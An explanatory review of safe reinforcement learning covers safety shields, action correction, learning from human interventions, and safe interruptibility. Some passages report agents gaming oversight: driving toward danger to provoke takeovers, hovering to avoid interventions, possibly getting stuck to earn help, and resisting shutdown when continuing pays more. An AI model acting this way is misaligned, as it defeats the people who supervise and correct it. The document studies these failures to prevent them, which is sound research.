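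One method, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, can handle safe sets of any shape, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible beyond four variables. Even a drone that can only fly in a vertical plane has six, for its position, tilt and their rates of change. Set-based methods enclose the reachable states in simple shapes such as zonotopes, which are symmetrical and have flat sides. For most such shapes, the computation grows only polynomially. The shape may also include states the machine can't reach, in which case the program rejects some safe actions.

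A control barrier function summarises safety in a single number h(s), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The check limits how fast this number may fall:

$$\nabla h(s)\,\big(m(s) + b(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes. It combines the machine's motion without any action, m(s), with the effect of the action, b(s)a. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does, so h may fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero.

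For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is 14 − 10 = 4 m. At 10 m/s, braking at b m/s² makes h fall at 10 − 2b m/s. If α(h) = h, h may fall at no more than 4 m/s, so the car has to brake at 3 m/s² or harder. If α(h) = 2h, braking at 1 m/s² is enough for now, but the car will have to brake harder later. This assumes that the program adjusts the brakes continuously. If it made a decision only every half second, it would need an extra margin.

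Barrier functions are fast to use when the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, because finding the closest safe action is then a quadratic program, which computers solve efficiently. Finding the barrier function h is harder, since for complicated machines the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Moving obstacles add to the difficulty.

Predictive control checks an action by looking for a plan that begins with it. The plan must bring the machine, within a fixed number of steps, to a state where a simple controller can keep it safe forever. For the car, this state could be standing still in front of the wall. The program carries out the first action of the plan and keeps the rest as a backup. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one.

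The plan has to be long enough for the car to stop. From 10 m/s, even full braking takes four steps to stop the car, so a program that plans only three steps ahead would find no safe action. Each added step makes the calculation larger, and the program has to repeat it at every decision. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often have to use only linear models for fast machines.

| Check | Model it needs | How the cost grows |
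|---|---|---|
| Shield from a temporal-logic rule | Finite model with everything the environment might do | In proportion to the number of states, which multiplies with each variable |
| Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Exponentially with the number of variables |
| Set-based reachability | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Polynomially for most shapes |
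| Control barrier function | Equations in which the action enters linearly, and a suitable h | Low in use, but up to exponential for finding h |
| Predictive control | Equations of motion and a safe place for the plan to end | With the length of the plan, at every decision |

### Replacement, projection and masking

Once the program determines that holding speed is unsafe, it has to make the car do something else. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into three groups.

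In action replacement, the program substitutes any safe action, whether or not it resembles the proposed one. It might use a failsafe controller that always brakes fully. After half a second, the car would be 9.6 m from the wall and would need only 5.6 m to stop. The program could also pick a safe action at random, which here means braking at 2.95 m/s² on average. Replacement is usually the easiest method to build, because the program needs to find only one safe action, not all of them. Krasowski and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent ranks several actions and the program carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

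In action projection, the program carries out the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

The car brakes at about 0.91 m/s², which takes it to the edge of the safe set. Half a second later it is travelling at 9.55 m/s and is 9.11 m from the wall, which is the distance it needs to stop, so full braking is the only safe action left. Projection also requires a measure of distance between actions, and on a game board it isn't obvious whether "up" or "down" is closer to "right".

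In action masking, the program removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. On square 33, next to the lava, the mask lowers a beginner's probability of moving right from one quarter to zero and raises the probability of each other move to one third. Masking is simple when the list of actions is short, but the program has to check every action, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the list.

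Masking is harder when actions are numbers, because the program has to fit all the agent's possible outputs into the safe range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) does this with a ray mask, which draws a line from the centre of the safe range through the proposed action and shortens the action's distance from the centre so that every possible proposal fits. If the car can also accelerate at up to 5 m/s², a proposal of full acceleration becomes braking at 0.91 m/s², holding speed becomes braking at about 2.2 m/s², and full braking stays the same.

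The methods give the agent very different experience. If an untrained agent proposes every acceleration from −5 to +5 m/s² equally often, about 59 percent of its proposals are unsafe. Projection turns all of these into braking at 0.91 m/s², so the agent sees this one action repeatedly. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. The ray mask gives each proposal a different result, so the agent can still tell its choices apart.

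### Which correction works best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and keeping a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. All three methods used the same set of safe states, so any difference between them had to come from how they corrected actions.

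Every corrected agent stayed safe throughout. Without correction, the agents broke the rules during training, and some still did in the final tests, where three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent on the quadrotor task.

Random replacement earned the most reward on average and stepped in less often than projection. With the SAC algorithm on the quadrotor, replacement changed 5 percent of the trained agent's actions, while projection changed 52 percent. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection, by moving an action to the edge of the safe set, often leaves few safe actions for the next step, as it does for the car. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any are left. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems unsolvable, so the program needed a backup. The researchers do not recommend projection unless a suitable barrier function or predictive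 controller already exists.

The results behind the average vary a lot. The table gives the mean reward (higher is better) on the quadrotor task for two widely used algorithms, PPO and TD3, when the agents learned from the actions they had proposed.

| Algorithm | No correction | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
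| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

A different correction ranks first in each row. Masking ranks first with TD3 but last with continuous PPO. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, which was often around 0.1 for PPO. The pendulum results didn't help rank the corrections, since nearly all the combinations did about equally well there.

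Both tasks also favour corrections that push the agent toward the middle of the safe set, because the agent has to stay there anyway. Stolz and colleagues compared masking with random replacement on a wider range of tasks, using PPO and ten seeds. In one task, the agent had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. In another, a simulated two-legged walker had to stay within a power limit, which restricts its actions but is not a safety rule. Their generator mask describes the allowed actions as combinations of fixed directions and lets the agent choose how much of each to use.

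| Task | Share of actions allowed | No correction | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walker | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

Masking and random replacement performed about equally on the quadrotors, but masking did much better on the other two tasks. Random replacement can keep a drone near its hovering point, but a random step is a poor way to get around an obstacle. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when it leaves a fairly large share of actions available. The walker doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the smallest share of available actions and one of the largest gaps between the methods. Stolz and colleagues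 did not test failsafe replacement or projection.

On the walker, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with no correction, 2.5 times with replacement and 2.7 times with the ray mask. Another mask, which sampled from the agent's own probabilities within the allowed set, took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out of that task.

More recently, researchers have looked for better ways to train agents with projection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study action aliasing, in which projection turns different unsafe actions into the same safe one. For the car, holding speed and accelerating hard both become braking at 0.91 m/s² and bring the same reward, so the agent can't tell that holding speed was closer to being safe.

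The damage depends on how the agent learns. If engineers treat the projection as part of the environment, the agent gradually learns what its proposals lead to. They can also build the projection into the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would alter the executed action. In the car, a small change to an unsafe proposal wouldn't alter the executed action at all, so the agent gets no hint about which way to change. With TD3, several agents trained in this way never learned the more complex tasks. Adding a penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions solved the problem. With the penalty, the agents did at least as well as those that treated the projection as part of the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports training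 agents through the correction, using a ray mask as well as a projection.

The results from Stolz and colleagues support replacement as a good first choice when the agent has to stay near a safe resting point. Masking looks better when the agent has to travel close to danger and the program can calculate the whole safe set quickly enough. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues as evidence that replacement performs best, which is a broader conclusion than these results support. Projection might do better with the added penalty, but Markgraf and colleagues did not test it against replacement or masking.

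### Mixing the teacher's action with the agent's

A program can also take a weighted average of the agent's and teacher's actions, as Rosenstein and Barto's controller does. If the agent's action is to hold speed and the teacher's is to brake at 5 m/s², a teacher weight of about 0.18 makes the car brake at about 0.91 m/s². For the car, the smallest safe weight gives the same result as projection, and any higher weight is also safe and adds a margin. The weight can change gradually so that the car doesn't jerk when the teacher steps in.

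This works because the car's safe actions form one unbroken range, so any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. The car with a tree ahead has two separate safe ranges, and a mixture can fall into the gap between them. When actions have several dimensions, the safe set has to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The program can avoid the problem by running the blended action through the safety function before carrying it out. The masks of Stolz and colleagues also require a convex set, and they say that separate safe regions would need other methods.

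### Wrong models and wrong measurements

The proof shows only that an action is safe in the model, so the program can approve a dangerous action if the model is wrong. Projection leaves no margin for such errors because it changes the agent's action as little as possible. Suppose the road is wet and the car can actually brake at only 4 m/s². Under projection, the car brakes first at 0.91 m/s² and then fully, but it hits the wall at about 4.3 m/s. If the program had replaced the first proposal with full braking, the car would have stopped 1.5 m short of the wall.

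Engineers can plan for the weaker brakes from the start. A program that assumed 4 m/s² would require the car to brake at 2.7 m/s² or harder straight away, and the car would then stop in time on a wet road. In general, the model has to include the worst disturbance that can occur. Krasowski and colleagues point out that some predictive controllers can't give a hard guarantee because they learn their model from data with methods that set no firm limit on the disturbance.

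A program can also test the model while the agent is running. Krasowski and colleagues describe a system by Fulton and Platzer with two monitors. One permits only verified actions, and the other compares what happens with the model's predictions. A later version starts with several models and stays safe if at least one of them is always correct. However, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes are weak, for example, only after the car has used them.

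Wrong measurements cause similar accidents. If the car's sensor shows 14 m when the wall is 13 m away, projection leads to a crash at about 3.2 m/s. Subtracting the largest possible sensor error from each reading would prevent this, but that requires knowing how large the error can be. The manufacturer of a distance sensor may supply this figure. There is no comparable limit for a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian, because the program receives no information that there is anything to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues say that engineers therefore need to verify the perception system too.

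Other people are also difficult to model. If the program assumes that another driver might do anything, it may find no safe action on any road. Engineers often settle for a weaker guarantee called legal safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a failure by the agent. This lets the agent drive, but its passengers can still be hurt in such a collision.

### The cost of too much caution

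Each allowance for error makes the set of approved actions smaller. A car that stays parked passes every check, so a very cautious program may leave the agent nothing useful to learn. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) used masks to build people's rules of thumb into agents for business planning problems. The masks helped, especially early in training, but overly strict ones kept the agents from learning the best policy.

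*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) uses a four-by-four board to show how a rule can keep an agent from learning the value of an action. One rule lets the agent move right only after two consecutive moves up. The agent can then never move right in the bottom two rows, so it never learns whether doing so would increase its reward. Another rule forbids two consecutive moves right, but the agent can still try every action on every square if it arrives by a suitable route.

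Chen gives a condition for deciding in advance whether an agent restricted by a rule can still find the policy that would be best without the rule. The condition applies only if the environment is known and involves no chance. It is more useful for rules about the order of moves than for rules against entering lava, since an agent that is never allowed into the lava will never learn its value and doesn't need to.

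Better models reduce the conflict between safety and reward, but they take longer to compute. Stolz and colleagues point out that calculating a tight safe set can take more time than the agent saves by learning faster. If a car's program must choose an action every half second, it has no time to calculate a more exact set, so it may have to use a rough one and brake earlier than necessary.

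## What should the agent learn from being corrected?

When a teacher changes an action, the record of that step contains two actions instead of one. In the braking example, the car proposes to hold its speed and the program makes it brake at 0.91 m/s² instead. Half a second later, the car is 4.89 m closer to the wall. If the reward is the number of metres travelled, the software has to credit the reward of 4.89 to one of the two actions, and it can also add a penalty for the unsafe proposal.

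### Four ways to record one step

Krasowski and colleagues describe four versions of the learning tuple, all with the same starting state and the same next state. The table uses a penalty of 10.

| Tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Hold speed | 4.89 |
| Penalty | Hold speed | 4.89 − 10 = −5.11 |
| Safe action | Brake at 0.91 m/s² | 4.89 |
| Both | One record of each of the previous two kinds | −5.11 and 4.89 |

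The naive tuple is accurate as long as the teacher stays, but the agent can't learn from it that its proposal was dangerous. It can learn this from the penalty tuple.

Recording only the safe action tuple leaves the agent's estimate for the rejected proposal unchanged, which can lead to endless corrections. Suppose every step in the lava world gives a reward of -1. The moves the agent has tried soon have negative estimates, while moving right from square 33 keeps its starting estimate of zero. The agent then prefers this fatal move on every visit, and the teacher has to correct it each time. Recording both tuples avoids these repeated corrections.

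The safe action tuple causes a different problem for on-policy methods, one that off-policy methods don't have. A basic on-policy method draws an action from its policy, then makes that action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. This works because the agent seldom draws unlikely actions, so they have little influence on the average update. Suppose the agent on square 33 proposes "right" 97 percent of the time and each of the other three moves 1 percent of the time, and the teacher always replaces "right" with "up". The record then contains "up" on 98 percent of visits, so its results count 98 times as much as they should. If going up is slightly worse than expected, the agent quickly learns to avoid the safe move.

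Of the 16 earlier general-purpose methods for which Krasowski and colleagues list a tuple, eight used the naive tuple, six added a penalty and two recorded the safe action. In their quadrotor benchmark, however, the penalty tuple gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five learning algorithms, with both random replacement and projection. Even with a simple constant penalty, these agents earned more reward than the average agent trained without any correction.

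Recording the safe action, alone or together with the penalty, seemed to help with projection but made results worse with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the recorded action itself. The effect was most noticeable with PPO, an on-policy method. They recommend the penalty tuple where possible, and the safe action tuple only for off-policy methods. They also warn that other tasks may need a carefully chosen penalty, and that an agent could learn to avoid the penalty without doing the task.

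### Using the intervention as the reward

The four tuples all need a reward from the environment. Engineers often can't write one for a robot, since it is hard to express in a formula how well a robot has unfolded a cloth. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use the interventions themselves as the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the teacher intervenes right after action } a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

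The teacher can then control the robot for a few steps before handing it back. An off-policy algorithm learns from all the steps, including the teacher's. Its value estimates carry the −1 for an intervention back to earlier actions. With γ = 0.9, an action that inevitably leads to an intervention two steps later is worth −0.81, so the agent learns to avoid the whole sequence of actions that leads to the danger.

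The method relies on when the teacher intervenes and doesn't require the teacher to act well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated this driver would learn to brake at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

They tested this with simulated teachers of varying skill. A separate value function judged how good each action was. When the teacher's action was better than the agent's by more than a margin δ, the teacher intervened about 95 percent of the time, and otherwise about 5 percent. Another set of teachers intervened at random. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and moving a two-legged walker or a one-legged hopper forward. A score of 100 means a very good policy. The comparison method is HG-DAgger, which imitates the teacher's corrections.

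| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, teacher judges value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The walker agent reached 103 with a teacher that scored only 20. But the simulated teacher was weak only at acting, because the value function that decided when to intervene could come from a much better policy. When Luo and colleagues made the value function worse, the agents got worse too. Imitation also did well when the teacher was good and gave plenty of examples. With the strongest walker teacher and random interventions at 85 percent of steps, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF. The hopper learned fairly well even from random interventions, so the starting data or the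 teacher's own actions probably also helped there.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance in 20 minutes, with a 100 percent success rate, and to unfold a cloth with a 95 percent success rate. Real people can therefore time their interventions well enough for the method to work, at least on these two tasks.

### Valuing the person's action above the agent's

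RLIF gives no special credit to the action the teacher chose. HACO, a method for driving from Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, does. It also has no environmental reward. When a person takes over the car, the program records both the agent's rejected action a_n and the person's action a_h. It then trains a value function Q to minimise

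$$\big(y - Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I\,\big[Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\big]$$

where â is the executed action and I is 1 if the person intervened and 0 otherwise. The second part lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the person's. The first part spreads these values to earlier steps. It is an ordinary learning update without a reward, in which the target y is the discounted value of the next step plus a small bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied.

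With this value function alone, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. Being rescued led to states with high values, so it paid to make the person take over. Li and colleagues therefore charge the agent a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The cost depends on the angle between the agent's action and the person's, each of which combines steering with acceleration or braking. It is 0 if the actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The size of the actions doesn't matter, so the cost is 0 if the car brakes gently when the person brakes hard, though the value function Q can still differ between gentle and hard braking. A second value function, Q_int, adds up the expected future costs, and the agent chooses actions that make Q − Q_int large while keeping its choices varied.

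With a constant penalty of 1, the car never moved. People react late, and by the time they take over, the agent may already be correcting its own mistake. A constant penalty punishes the agent for this correct action, whereas a penalty based on the angle is small if the agent was already doing what the person then does.

In the main experiment, a person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised a car in a driving simulator. Li and colleagues then tested the agents without the person on 50 new scenes. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a penalty for collisions. IWR is an imitation method that gives extra weight to the person's takeovers.

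| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |

Training with HACO took about 50 minutes, and the person controlled the car for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. The trained agent still had 0.79 violations per drive, compared with 0.16 for a human driver. It also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, probably because people tend to intervene by slowing the car down.

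The agent also did worse when the person took over rarely but for longer, succeeding in only 40 percent of the tests. Each experiment involved one person, and the researchers ran this variation and some others only once, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones. In a second simulator, HACO matched PPO's 35 percent success rate with 8,000 steps instead of 500,000.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea. The method labels the person's actions with high values and the agent's rejected actions with low ones. The usual learning update then spreads these labels to the steps where the agent acted freely. The method needs only small changes to existing algorithms and works with both continuous and discrete actions. With people supervising, it learned several control tasks, including driving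 in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

### Avoiding interventions is not the same as doing the task

A teacher watching a spacecraft land might intervene only when it descends too fast near the ground. The agent can avoid all interventions by landing gently or by never going near the ground. In simulation, an RLIF agent learned to stay in the air.

This example comes from Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, who analyse when the problem occurs. They describe each policy by the share of time d(s,a) it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s,a) is the probability that the teacher intervenes, the policy's intervention rate is

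$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

For example, if the teacher stops every fast descent and nothing else, and the lander spends 2 percent of its time in fast descents, the intervention rate is 0.02. An agent that only avoids interventions looks for a policy with the lowest rate.

If all random policies are allowed, the possible values of d form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. Because the rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate lie on one face of the polytope, which can be a single corner or a whole side. If the teacher stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. But if the teacher stops only one bad action in one state, the face is large and contains many policies that are useless for the task.

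Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the teacher is by the largest difference in true reward r* between any two policies on this face:

$$\sup_{d,\,d'}\ \sum_{s,a} \big[d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\big]\,r^*(s,a)$$

The teacher is informative if the best and worst policies that avoid interventions differ little in average reward per step, because every policy that avoids interventions is then nearly as good as the best of them. If landing earns an average of 0.5 per step, hovering earns −0.1, and neither causes an intervention, the difference is at least 0.6.

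Luo and colleagues had proved a limit on how much reward an RLIF agent can lose, but it is weak for a tolerant teacher. The limit includes the term

$$\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where δ is the loss in value the teacher tolerates before intervening, and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the teacher or the policy the teacher uses as a standard. A lander that stays in the air differs from a good pilot almost all the time, so ε is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a margin of δ = 1 allows a loss of 100, which is everything the agent could earn.

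### Staying near a prior policy

Some other source of information has to determine which of the intervention-free policies the agent should choose. Pronovost and colleagues use a prior policy π₀, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

D_KL measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the prior, and ω sets the weight of this difference. The paper proves that, as ω approaches zero, the agent keeps to the policies that avoid interventions and, among these, behaves as if taking action a earned a reward of log π₀(a|s), plus a bonus for varied actions. In the same limit, RLIF has only the bonus for varied actions.

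Suppose that near the landing pad, the prior gives descending a probability of 60 percent and climbing 10 percent. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.5 and −2.3, so the RIFT agent's penalty is 1.8 larger for climbing than for descending. An RLIF agent receives no penalty for either action as long as the teacher doesn't intervene.

Pronovost and colleagues also prove that this kind of objective reduces the intervention rate compared with the prior, unless the prior already has the lowest possible rate. A lower intervention rate doesn't guarantee that the agent does the task better. They show that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies is best for every reward, so how well the agent does the task depends on how much useful information the prior contains.

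In the experiments, a simulated teacher could only press an emergency stop. It never took over to demonstrate a recovery, so RLIF had less to learn from than in its original tests. The table shows how often agents landed the simulated lander successfully when the interventions were late or wrong.

| Teacher | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
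| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that should trigger a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Has a 90% chance of a false alarm in each attempt | 67% | 91% |
| Has a 99% chance of a false alarm in each attempt | 59% | 61% |

RIFT also did better than RLIF on a simulated running robot and a two-legged walker. The difference was largest when the interventions contained little information and the prior was good. These priors came from imitating an optimal policy, so they already contained a lot of information about the task. To test whether this explained RIFT's advantage, the researchers trained a prior from the interventions alone. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed this rate, as the theory predicts.

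RIFT did more than copy its prior. In one version, the teacher also stopped descents at speeds an expert would use. The agent learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt at landing.

After an emergency stop, Pronovost and colleagues set the target for the last action to −1 plus the discounted value of the next state, as if the flight had continued. Treating the episode as finished would make the target −1 alone. In one test, they set the penalty for interventions to zero but counted each stop as the end of the episode. The agent still learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed, because ending an episode meant losing all the later reward. Any teacher who ends attempts early risks the same result.

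### When do people really intervene?

Luo and colleagues' simulated teacher reacts to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, totalling 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers then used well-trained value functions to judge each step.

The robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good as its actions at other times, but people tended to step in when it had not moved closer to success for a while, or had moved further away. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations and often followed a different plan from the one the robot finally learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

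RLIF gives the −1 to the last action before the intervention, even though that action may be no worse than the previous 20. Imitation also has a problem, because it copies the teacher's correction even when the correction is clumsy.

Q-OIL rewards the agent for trying what the person did. It adds a bonus b to each step the person controls, on top of an ordinary reward for completing the task. This could teach the robot to get stuck on purpose so that someone comes to help. With a bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the step before the intervention would gain 0.45. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward r. The second, which guides the policy, has the target

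$$r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The future value comes from the first function, which contains no bonuses, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of the step before the intervention. As people intervene less, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the data and the bonus has less effect. The policy is also weakly trained to imitate the corrections.

Four people then trained robots in two simulated tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF did not learn the tasks in the steps available. In Luo and colleagues' own experiment, a robot arm using RLIF did learn from a real person, so the result may depend on the task or the length of training as well as on people's timing.

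On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 percent less human effort. It also improved a pretrained robot model on two-armed tasks. The robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of 30 attempts, compared with none for the best alternative. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70 percent of 10 attempts, compared with 30 percent for the best alternative.

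### Interventions as preferences

An intervention can also mean that the person prefers one action to another in this situation, without implying that the preferred action is ideal. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, build this into the policy's training. Their robot learns from a reward of 1 for success, using the executed actions, and the program also stores the pair of preferred and rejected actions. For each such pair, it minimises

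$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

where ã is the agent's current action, a_p is the person's and a_w is the rejected one. This moves the agent toward the person's action and away from the rejected action. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the push. A network learns to predict it from the difference between the estimated values of the person's action and the agent's current one. If the person's action is worth 2 more, the target for β is 0.88. If the agent's is worth 2 more, it is 0.12, so the person's advice gradually loses influence where the agent has learned something better. In states where nobody intervened, the program pushes β toward zero.

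Mo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a soft sandbag. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded without a person's help. HIL-SERL adds the corrections to the stored experience of an off-policy learner. SILRI also pulls the policy toward a second network that imitates the corrections.

| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
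|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HACO did much worse than in the driving simulator, where it had also learned without a task reward. Mo and colleagues think the missing reward was the reason. A test of their own method supports this. When they removed the part that learns from the reward, the success rate on the bell task fell from 100 to 34 percent. With β fixed at 0.5 everywhere, the success rate was 76 percent.

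On the sandbag task, SILRI and OHP-RL performed almost equally well when the person moved the robot close to the right path. When the researchers had the person only move the robot away from danger, without helping it with the task, SILRI's success rate dropped to 30 percent and OHP-RL's to 52 percent. When corrections don't show how to do the task well, the success rate evidently drops more for an agent that imitates them.

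### Learning only the difference

Retraining a large robot model on site may be impractical. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to add a correction to the model's actions. The network's target is the person's action minus the model's action. If the model wants to move the gripper 5 mm to the right and the person moves it 3 mm to the left, the correction is 8 mm to the left.

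When the small network sees only the camera images and the robot's position, it has to learn in which situations the large model goes wrong, and by how much. Guo and colleagues prove that if the network also receives the model's action as an input, the task becomes equivalent to imitating the person from scratch. The network can subtract the model's action exactly, and then has to produce the person's whole action by itself. That is too hard for a small network with few examples, and it wastes what the large model can do.

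With two hours of human data, this method raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent, more than HG-DAgger or HIL-SERL achieved. It needs no reward or exploration, but it can only be as good as the person's corrections.

### Matching the signal to the teacher

A program that checks actions against a model intervenes at exactly the right step, so a penalty on the proposed action is a precise signal. An off-policy agent can also learn from the executed action. Learning from it is more useful if the program chooses actions that help with the task than if it always brakes fully, because the agent should learn not to need full braking.

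A person who can only press an emergency stop does not show the agent a better action. A reward of −1 for each stop is enough on its own only if the person is strict about everything that matters for the task. If the person only prevents crashes, the agent should also have a task reward or a good prior policy.

When a skilled driver takes over quickly, it makes sense to value the driver's actions above the agent's, and imitation may also work if there are enough examples. But most people who supervise robots intervene late and often make clumsy corrections, so a bonus or a preference that fades as the agent improves is a better choice. Q-OIL and OHP-RL both need a task reward to do this. In the OHP-RL experiments, a classifier that recognised success in the camera images provided that reward.

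## Does the agent learn to seek or avoid correction?

A correction can change what an agent learns even if nobody attaches a penalty to it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot earns nothing for the trip.

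If the robot counts the interruptions, a trip outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for staying inside, so it learns to stay inside. If it doesn't count them, a trip is worth 1 and it keeps going out. The engineers gave the outside job the larger reward because it matters more, and the person only meant to keep the robot dry, so a robot that counts the interruptions learns the wrong job.

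Staying inside is a fairly harmless way to avoid the person. But by the same arithmetic, the robot would prefer any plan that prevents the shutdown with a small enough loss of reward. If preventing it took 0.2 off the robot's reward per trip, going outside would be worth 0.8, more than either of the other plans. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that an agent that maximises its expected reward will resist shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than stopping.

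### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Their first step is to make an interruption look like the agent's own decision. The software temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another one, π^INT, which might step back from a cliff or stop all movement. In state s, the agent then takes action a with probability

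$$\theta\,I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

where I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold for every I and π^INT, under at least one schedule in which θ rises to 1.

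Q-learning can meet this definition and Sarsa can't, because their updates use different next actions. Suppose the robot is outside and the work ends after one box. It can carry the box for a reward of 1 or shut down for 0, and the person forces it to shut down half the time. The table shows the value each algorithm gives to going outside, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Value of going outside |
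|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 1 |
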